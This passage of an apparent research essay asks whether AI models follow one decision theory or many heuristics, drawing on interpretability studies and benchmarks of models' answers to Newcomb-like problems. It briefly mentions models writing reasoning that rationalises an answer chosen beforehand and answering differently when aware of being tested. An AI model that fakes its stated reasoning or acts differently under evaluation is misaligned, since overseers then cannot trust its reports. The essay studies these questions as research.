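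The hospital planner also has something like a decision theory, but it is in the classifier rather than the optimiser. Suppose senior surgeons are sued more often because they get the hardest cases, and the classifier can't see how hard a case is. If the classifier learns from ordinary records, it estimates P(lawsuit | plan), and the planner avoids senior surgeons much as the EDT agent avoids the kitten. If it learns from an experiment that assigned surgeons at random, it estimates P(lawsuit | do(plan)), and the planner may well prefer them, even though the optimiser still picks the plan with the lowest score.

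### People and long tasks

A collection of heuristics can apparently add up to an agent that has goals and schemes to achieve them, as humans do. The brain presumably has no separate component for goals, yet people pursue aims for decades, find new means when the old ones fail, and sometimes deceive others to get what they want. The human example gives less reason to think that we could forecast such an agent's decision theory, because people can make and carry out long-term plans without any settled approach to Newcomb's problem.

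Long tasks may also favor a general decision procedure over many heuristics. If a task has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10^20 possible sequences, and training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A network that can work out the consequences of each option will do better than one that relies on having seen something similar. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest that the training method matters too. When a language model learns to predict text, it receives the correct next word even after a bad prediction, so it loses little by failing to plan. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage planning more strongly.

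These are good reasons to expect planning, and Byrnes would say that anyone asking about very powerful AI has already assumed planning. But they give no reason to expect CDT or EDT in particular, because a long task needn't involve a predictor or a copy.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

On simple tasks, researchers can look inside a network to check whether it uses a general method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching, in which they replaced one component's activity on a prompt with its activity on a different prompt and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, they found a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on these problems.

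In the later layers of the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to get the answers right. Most followed a simple rule. One neuron, for example, raised the score of every answer between 150 and 180 whenever the result of a subtraction fell in that range. Each neuron raises the scores of many answers, and the correct answer ends up with the highest score because several neurons raise it at once. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a heuristic of this sort. When they disabled all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems that heuristic applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent.

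Column addition is a short, general method that children learn at school, but these models seem to have learned what Nikankin and colleagues call a "bag of heuristics" instead. In another of the four models, Pythia 6.9B, the heuristics built up gradually over training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. The models may have learned heuristics because they read a number like 226 as a single token, which hides the digits that column addition works on. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models which read one digit at a time might work differently. If tokenization is the reason, column addition is another rule that is short when written down but not short for the network to encode.

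*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) contrasts the heuristics with more structured pathways found by other researchers, some of which handle a sum digit by digit, and concludes that there is still no unified account. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier research on a set of attention connections that carry the numbers in plain sums but fail on word problems and code. A model might similarly use different mechanisms for a payoff table and a story about two market stalls, even if both describe the same game.

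### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict almost perfectly without learning the law behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws. None was Newton's, and three left out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the right law every time.

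Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had separate heuristics for separate tasks. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of this failure to how the transformer received its data. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates instead and added random noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

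With these changes, a network given 100 past positions still didn't learn Newton's law. It seemed to fit an ellipse to the whole orbit and continue the curve. The researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with an R² of only about 0.9. When they gave the network only the last two positions, they could read the forces better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999. The network given 100 positions made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

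This closely parallels the choice between decision theories. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces agree about the orbits in the training data but differ in what else they can explain. The network learned something coherent, which is encouraging for someone who expects a single procedure. But which model it learned depended on how much of the past its input included, even though the two theories' description lengths on paper stayed the same.

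### Search inside game-playing networks

The best evidence for general methods comes from games. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network that suggests moves for the chess engine Leela. On difficult puzzles that the network solved, a probe (a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity) identified the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Corrupting the network's activity on the square where that later move lands could cut the probability of the right first move, for example from 50 to 13 per cent. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

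Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They examined which move the network would choose at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but was later displaced; the network solved 23,601 similar puzzles. Its look-ahead worked normally in the puzzles it got wrong, but the late layers had shifted towards safer play, and many of the right moves were sacrifices. When the researchers altered the network's activity to counter this shift, it found the right move in 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

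Finding an algorithm in a network isn't enough to predict how the network will act. A model might compute that cooperating with its copy is better by the standards of evidential decision theory (EDT), then defect because a later layer applies a heuristic for undercutting competitors. Measuring the length of the EDT computation would describe a real part of the network, but not the procedure that determined its choice.

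Planning has a larger role in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports an internal plan that predicted a network's moves about 50 steps ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes how such plans formed in a network with no built-in planner or model of the game. The network extended paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and dropped routes that turned out to be blocked.

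Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism. The network stores its plan in 59 of its 96 channels, each of which holds a grid of values for the board. Erasing the values these 59 carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. The researchers consider the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal.

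The Sokoban network is about as close as anyone has come to finding a separate planner inside a trained network, and even here the goal isn't fully separate from the planner. Training subtracted 0.1 points of reward for each step, which favored short paths, but the values in the path channels don't take a path's length into account. The network extends every path a few squares at a time, and a short path usually connects a box to a target before a long one does. The preference for short paths comes from how the planner runs, so it isn't stored anywhere that it could be changed separately. There may also be no fact about which decision theory the network follows, since nothing in Sokoban predicts the player's actions and P(e | a) always equals P(e | do(a)).

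### Planning a rhyme

Language models can also plan. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen recount that the model represented the rhyming word before writing it. When the researchers altered this representation, both the last word and the words leading up to it changed.

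Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability to plan ahead in open models of the Qwen 3 family with up to 14 billion weights. They started with an easier task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made it worse at this, so it was using the planned word to choose the article. When writing couplets, the larger models often prepared the rhyme early but seldom wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it.

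Planning improved with model size, but the models used different circuits for different tasks. Hanna and Ameisen call these abilities "piecemeal" and think models first learn to plan where it helps most in training. The strongest current models are much larger, so they probably plan more, but it doesn't follow that they use one shared mechanism.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show how easy it is to overestimate planning. They tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the end of the first line. When they replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, up to 63 per cent of Gemma 3 27B's completions switched to the new rhyme. In every other model, hardly any did, so the information was present but the model wasn't using it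 at that point. Similarly, finding "the other player is my copy" or even the expected payoffs under EDT with a probe inside a language model would not by itself show that the model uses them to decide.

### The length of a mixture

If a network uses different rules in different contexts, its description has to include each rule and the condition that triggers it. Write cᵢ for the condition that activates a rule and rᵢ for the response. Ignoring any code that the rules share,

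L(mixture) = Σᵢ [L(cᵢ) + L(rᵢ)]

Suppose a model meets only three kinds of Newcomb-like problem, and its world model already contains the concepts it needs. If it takes 12 bits to pick out each context and 6 bits to pick out each response, three separate heuristics take 54 bits in total. The length of pure CDT or pure EDT isn't part of this sum unless one of the responses is to apply that theory.

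| Context | Bits | Model's choice | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy puzzle with a predictor | 18 | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Setting prices against a copy | 18 | Slash | Hold | Slash |
| Sharing memory with a copy | 18 | Share | Share | Take more |

The mixture takes 54 bits and follows neither theory. Seven other mixtures have the same length, one for each of the other ways to fill in the three choices. Suppose also that pure EDT takes 50 bits and pure CDT 58. If training followed a strict simplicity prior and nothing in the data favoured any of these procedures, EDT would be 256 times as likely as CDT. Each mixture would be 16 times as likely as CDT, so the eight mixtures together would be half as likely as EDT. The chance that the model holds its price would be about 83 per cent.

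Suppose training rewards slashing the price until the model always does it. This rules out EDT and the four mixtures that hold the price. The four remaining mixtures are together 64 times as likely as CDT, and they are evenly split on the other two problems, so the chance that the model takes both boxes is about 51 per cent. A forecaster who considered only EDT and CDT would instead conclude that the model now follows CDT.

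This changes with more contexts. With ten, a complete list of separate rules takes 180 bits, far more than either theory. The main rival to CDT is then EDT with an exception for pricing games. This takes 50 + 18 = 68 bits, so CDT is about a thousand times as likely. But if pricing games are so prominent in the model's experience that the exception takes only three bits, EDT with the exception takes 53 bits and is 32 times as likely as CDT. The forecast therefore depends on the length of the exception as well as the lengths of the two theories, and the exception's length depends on which concepts the model already has.

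Kimi's results fall between one decision procedure and many separate heuristics. The effect of its training spread beyond games between copies, which wouldn't happen if it had a completely separate rule for each context. But most of its evidential answers survived. Its rules may share some parts, such as a general tendency to bring up causal arguments, and a description would count those parts only once.

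Real heuristics are probably less neatly separated than those in the table. The arithmetic neurons act together, and the answer depends on their combined strength. Suppose recognising a copy adds two points to "hold the price" and the idea of a competitor adds three points to "slash it". The model slashes the price, as CDT recommends, although it contains nothing like CDT. If the prompt calls the other vendor a colleague, the competitor heuristic may not activate, and the model would then hold its price. A full description would have to include each heuristic's strength as well as its condition and response.

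### A decision theory in the text

A model that reasons in writing can also follow a decision theory by recalling CDT from its training data, writing out the causal argument, and choosing the act that the argument supports. Its weights then have to contain a description of CDT, a tendency to bring it up, and a tendency to act on what it has written, but not a routine that computes P(e | do(a)) for the model's own acts. The procedure is partly in the text the model writes and lasts only while it is writing.

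One set of weights can then produce several procedures. Suppose a model answers the prompt about the market stalls 16 times. In ten answers it argues that its copy will reason the same way, and holds the price. In the other six it argues that it can't affect the copy's choice, and cuts the price sharply. It would make little sense to ask which single theory the network has. Reinforcement learning can make one argument more common without building a new way of evaluating acts.

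One could still call the more common argument simpler, but only in the sense that Carlsmith calls trivial. A developer could also make the other argument more common without changing any weights, by telling the model in the prompt which theory to use.

All this assumes that the written argument leads to the choice. A commenter on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, noticed a similarity between the rhymes and an example of faked reasoning in mathematics. In both, the model seems to select the ending first and then write text that leads to it. It might likewise select holding the price before it writes anything, and then produce an evidential argument to match. The decision procedure would then be in the network after all, and the text would be unreliable evidence of it.

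An experimenter could test whether a model's written reasoning affects its choice by stopping the model halfway through, replacing a causal argument with an evidential one of similar length, and letting it continue. If the final choice usually changes with the argument, the text at least partly determines the choice. If the model usually returns to its original choice, something in the network had probably already determined it. The result might well differ between a familiar puzzle, where the model has seen the usual answers many times, and a new problem that it has to work through.

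A model that can apply a theory in writing could also notice that its habits conflict and decide to stick to one theory, perhaps by leaving instructions for its later runs. Its choice would then depend on which arguments it found convincing. Simplicity might be one of them, since people often give it as a reason to prefer a theory, but it would then affect the choice through the model's reasoning rather than in the way the simplicity argument describes.

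## How consistently language models answer Newcomb-like problems

A model with one decision procedure should make the same choice in two problems that differ only in their story. Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma can be such a pair. With the payoffs given at the beginning, a player gives up one point by cooperating and gains two if the copy cooperates. This is Newcomb's problem with an open box that holds half as much money as the closed box does when full. In both problems, EDT recommends giving up the sure gain if the chance of a correct prediction, or of a matching choice, is above three quarters.

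The usual amounts in Newcomb's problem make taking one box much easier to justify than cooperating with a copy. With $1 million at stake in the closed box and $1,000 in the second, EDT recommends taking only the closed box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. An EDT agent that thinks a predictor has a two-thirds chance of being right about it, and a copy has a two-thirds chance of matching it, will therefore take one box but defect against the copy, without being inconsistent. A test of whether a model uses a single procedure across these problems has to match their payoffs as well as their structure.

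### Understanding and attitudes in DTBench

Oesterheld and colleagues introduced DTBench in 2024, in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Oesterheld wrote most of the multiple-choice questions. The dataset now has 407 questions that test understanding and 130 that test attitudes.

In the blackmail letter problem, "What would CDT recommend?" tests understanding, because the correct answer is to refuse whether or not one likes CDT. "Should the agent pay?" tests attitude, because EDT recommends paying while CDT and FDT recommend refusing.

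*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 was getting 98 per cent of the understanding questions right. Random guessing would get 40 per cent right, according to Epoch AI. The best models can identify what each theory recommends, so confusion about the theories can't explain much of their stated preferences.

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models which understood the problems better also tended to agree more with EDT, and that a model's attitudes were consistent across different types of question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same link in the company's recent models. Understanding and agreement with EDT also both rose at higher effort settings, where models reason more before answering.

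Among models that understood a scenario equally well, those that were more capable overall were more likely to favour EDT's answer to it. This comparison, which grouped questions about the same scenario, tested whether the link between capability and favouring EDT appeared only because weaker models' mistakes obscured a mild preference that all models shared.

In a later comparison, the correlation between understanding and rejecting CDT's answers was 0.97 for Anthropic's models and 0.55 for OpenAI's. But for Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts attitudes just as well as understanding does, so anything else that changed steadily from one release to the next could be the cause.

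### Agreement with EDT or with FDT

DTBench's attitude scores seldom distinguish EDT from FDT, but a model's written reasoning sometimes does. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it chose FDT's answer ten times. FDT therefore fits 100 of the 102 choices, and EDT fits at most 92.

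This is the best evidence that a language model applies one theory across many problems, but the FDT recommendations came from Mythos 5 itself, and Anthropic had no expert labels to check them against. A model that chose an answer first and then attributed it to FDT would agree with FDT just as often.

An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, was less consistent. Cooper, who checked the benchmark's questions, sorted those on which it didn't always give EDT's answer and classed sixteen as "confounded", because they also tested something other than the model's preferred theory. In one of these, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will train an agent to follow CDT more than EDT. When asked whether the assistant must warn the user, Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. This counts as favoring CDT, although a committed follower of EDT could easily give the same answer.

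Cooper thinks that EDT and FDT agree on 13 of the remaining 17 questions, so neither theory can explain the answers to those 13. If the 33 questions are the only exceptions among the 130, Opus 4.7 gave EDT's answer every time on the other 97, or 75 per cent.

One of the 13 questions resembles the smoking lesion, a classic puzzle in which a genetic lesion takes the place of the kitten problem's parasite and causes both cancer and a liking for smoking. CDT and FDT recommend smoking, which is itself harmless in the puzzle. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, but many of its defenders reply that an agent who notices its own urge to smoke already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. On Cooper's reading, both EDT and FDT recommend the equivalent of smoking in the DTBench question, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining. In an informal test in early 2026 that named the smoking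 lesion, its predecessor Opus 4.5 chose to smoke, with high confidence. A model that had memorised the answer to the famous puzzle, without a rule that covers both questions, would behave this way, though this comparison involves two different models and one question each.

### One box, but not always cooperation

Models seem to agree more about Newcomb's problem than about the twin dilemma. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blog post from June 2025, asked nine models whether they would take one box or two. All nine chose one, though Mistral Small first declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 compared the problem to cooperating with a perfect copy of itself. The survey used one short prompt and published one answer per model, so it shows only that one-boxing was the usual reply. The post also mentions pilot results in which cooperating with a twin was less popular than one-boxing,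 but it gives no figures, so these results only justify further study.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. When it included a similarity score, the models fell into several groups.

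| Model | Choice as stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From always defecting to always cooperating |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every level, including 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most (70%) at 80% similarity, then falls to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout, with slowly rising cooperation |

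EDT could produce the first pattern and CDT the second. Neither would produce Claude Haiku 4.5's pattern, since an agent that cooperates because the other player is similar has even more reason to cooperate with an exact copy. Kundu and colleagues took only ten samples at each level, so Haiku's true cooperation rate at 80 per cent similarity could be from about 40 to 90 per cent. The fall to zero above that level is harder to explain by chance.

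The six models in the first group switched to full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent similarity, but models with different switching points may still follow the same theory. Some models treated an 80 per cent score as an 80 per cent chance that the other player would make the same choice. For the rest of the time, they usually assumed that the other player would defect, and occasionally that it would do the opposite of whatever they did. With the payoffs used here, EDT recommends cooperating above 50 per cent on the first assumption and above 75 per cent on the second.

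Other results are harder to reconcile with any decision theory. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same measure as a difference between the players instead of a similarity. Kundu and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning mostly cited their own payoff and hardly ever the welfare of both players, so kindness doesn't seem to explain the cooperation either.

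Only GPT-4o appears in both this experiment and the 2025 survey. It chose one box in the survey and mixed its choices in the dilemma, even at 100 per cent similarity. These results don't establish that GPT-4o is inconsistent, because the tests may have used different versions of it, and a single answer about boxes can't show how often it would have chosen two.

### What an average can hide

A thesis from the University of Latvia, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, covers more problems than either. It used an algorithm to generate 64 Newcomb-like problems that varied in theme, payoffs and other features, and collected 5,760 answers from 15 models. On average, 84 per cent of the models' choices favoured EDT.

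In the thesis's test of understanding, models answered 93.8 per cent of the questions about EDT correctly, but only 48.7 per cent of those about CDT, which is about chance if those questions offered two acts. Some of the 84 per cent may therefore come from models that couldn't work out what CDT recommends, rather than from models that considered its recommendation and rejected it. The answers also provide less independent evidence than their large number suggests, because the problems share a few structures and the models probably share much of their training text.

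An average of 84 per cent is also compatible with very different kinds of model. One might give EDT's answer 84 per cent of the time on each problem, which would look like a single procedure with some noise. Another might always give it on 54 of the 64 problems and never on the other ten, which would look like a set of contextual heuristics. If each model answered every problem six times, the first would give EDT's answer all six times on only about 35 per cent of the problems, while the second would answer each problem the same way every time. Someone looking for a single decision procedure therefore needs the results for each problem as well as the average.

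### Why models favour one box

Models could have learned to take one box from their training text, perhaps from LessWrong, a forum that has produced a great deal of text on Newcomb's problem. In a 2013 survey of its users, 63 per cent favoured one box and 7 per cent two. Models that simply repeated what academic philosophers say should lean towards two boxes. According to *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, 31 per cent of philosophers in a 2020 survey favoured one box and 39 per cent two, while among decision theorists about a fifth favoured one and 73 per cent two.

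If this explanation is right, models should favour the theories that LessWrong favours, and their answers should shift when a prompt brings a different group to mind. Informal tests have found both. When the Kimi experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for their favourite decision theory, each named FDT all 100 times. In another test, Claude Fable took both boxes by default, but only one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

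Models also agree on many other philosophical questions. The philosopher David Freeborn gave several models the whole 2020 survey and found that they often agreed where philosophers are split (Northeastern University, *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*). He suggests that training data and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) may be responsible. A shared answer to Newcomb's problem therefore doesn't need an explanation specific to decision procedures. If some developers also train their models on the output of others' models, nine models that agree provide less evidence than nine independent observations would.

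Another possible explanation for the lean toward one box is that the case for it is easier to put into words. "The predictor is nearly always right, so people who take one box get rich" is a short argument, and a model that reasons in writing may follow whichever argument comes most easily. If so, the lean should grow with more reasoning. Anthropic found this when it raised the effort setting, though results from a later check by the benchmark's creators were too noisy to show much. But the argument for two boxes, that the money is already there, is just as short. And "smoking is a sign of cancer, so don't smoke" is also an easy argument, yet every model that answered the named puzzle chose to smoke.

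Human raters, whose judgments developers use to train models, may also prefer answers that sound thoughtful and cooperative. If so, the lean toward evidential answers should appear or grow during training on those judgments, and it should be strongest where the evidential answer is also the nicer one. Testing the same model before and after that training would settle the first prediction, but none of these studies did so. The second prediction fits poorly with modern models' defection in the plain prisoner's dilemma, where raters who liked cooperation would have had the same reason to reward it.

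If models have a simplicity bias, they should apply one short rule everywhere, even in problems that nobody has written about. If that rule is EDT, a model should pay the blackmailer, and it should abstain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem unless it accepts the reply about urges. Mythos 5 refused to pay, and usually sided with FDT when it thought the theories disagreed. An advocate of the simplicity explanation could reply that FDT is the short rule, but nobody knows how to measure FDT's length. These results are only weak evidence against the simplicity explanation, because a model might have an evidential routine but recite the published answer when it recognises a puzzle.

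The link with capability doesn't show which explanation is right. More capable models remember more of what they have read, reason at greater length and have probably had more training of every kind. They may also favour one box because it is the better answer for a system that others can easily predict. Developers could learn more by training two small models on the same text, but removing all discussion of decision theory for one of them. If the preference for one box disappeared in that model, the removed text would be its source. If the model still favoured one box in unfamiliar problems, a bias in training or the ease of the argument would become a more likely explanation.

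### Recognising the puzzle

When asked about the blackmail letter, Mythos 5 identified the puzzle and its source paper, recalled that the paper argues for refusing, wrote "The expected answer: No." and then gave that answer. Anthropic notes that the choice may partly reflect the model's awareness that it was taking a test. The reply shows that the model can recall the literature, but we can't infer from it what the model would do as a purchasing agent that received a threatening email with the same structure.

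Changing the amounts in a famous puzzle can show whether a model is reciting the usual answer. In the early 2026 test, the tester asked the seven models that chose one box whether they would still do so if the closed box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1 million. Only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched. DeepSeek assumed a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, which makes one box worth about $991 on average and both boxes about $1,010. At that accuracy, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Grok 4 calculated nearly the same numbers and still took one box. Since its own figures favoured taking both, this looks more like sticking to the usual answer than a sign of principle, as the tester saw it.

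Claude Opus 4.5 also stayed with one box, but for a better reason. It treated the predictor as reliable enough that taking one box would yield $1,001 and taking two would yield $1,000. The same answer can therefore come from a calculation or a habit, and only a problem with different numbers can show which produced it.

*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) studied models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that the phrasing of the task led them to presume things about it, even when they reasoned step by step. A test that uses only one story therefore can't show whether a model's answers come from such presumptions or from a decision theory.

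### A test without labels

A stronger test would place the choice inside an ordinary task. Suppose two agents manage separate queues of computing jobs. Each can keep a spare machine and finish one extra job, or release it and let the other agent finish two. These payoffs are those of the twin dilemma. Neither agent sees the other's decision before choosing. The prompt says whether the other agent is a copy and how often the two choices will match, but it doesn't mention games, dilemmas or decision theory.

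| Other agent | CDT | EDT | Habit of cooperating with copies | General generosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that matches 95% of the time | Keep | Release | Release | Release |
| Copy that matches 60% of the time | Keep | Keep | Release | Release |
| Different model, with an unrelated choice | Keep | Keep | Keep | Release |

The experimenter can make the matching rates true by giving both copies the same prompt and the same random numbers, so that they choose the same way. When the environment scores each copy against the other's choice, it first reverses that choice at random in 5 or 40 per cent of games.

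The experimenter would repeat all three situations in dozens of stories about, for example, sharing storage, booking delivery slots and dividing a research budget. A model with one decision procedure should give answers that match the same column in every story. If its answers match EDT's column when the task is about computing and CDT's when it is about prices, it has at least two procedures, or one that depends on more than beliefs and payoffs.

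Another situation could separate EDT from FDT. Suppose a hidden fault makes some servers crash and also makes the agents running on them more likely to start an optional clean-up, which is useful and harmless. If an agent can't detect the fault, CDT and FDT recommend starting the clean-up. EDT recommends against it if a crash would be bad enough, because starting the clean-up is evidence of the fault. The usual defence of smoking doesn't apply here, because the agent has no prior urge that it could notice. A model that has only memorised the answer to the smoking lesion may not recognise the resemblance.
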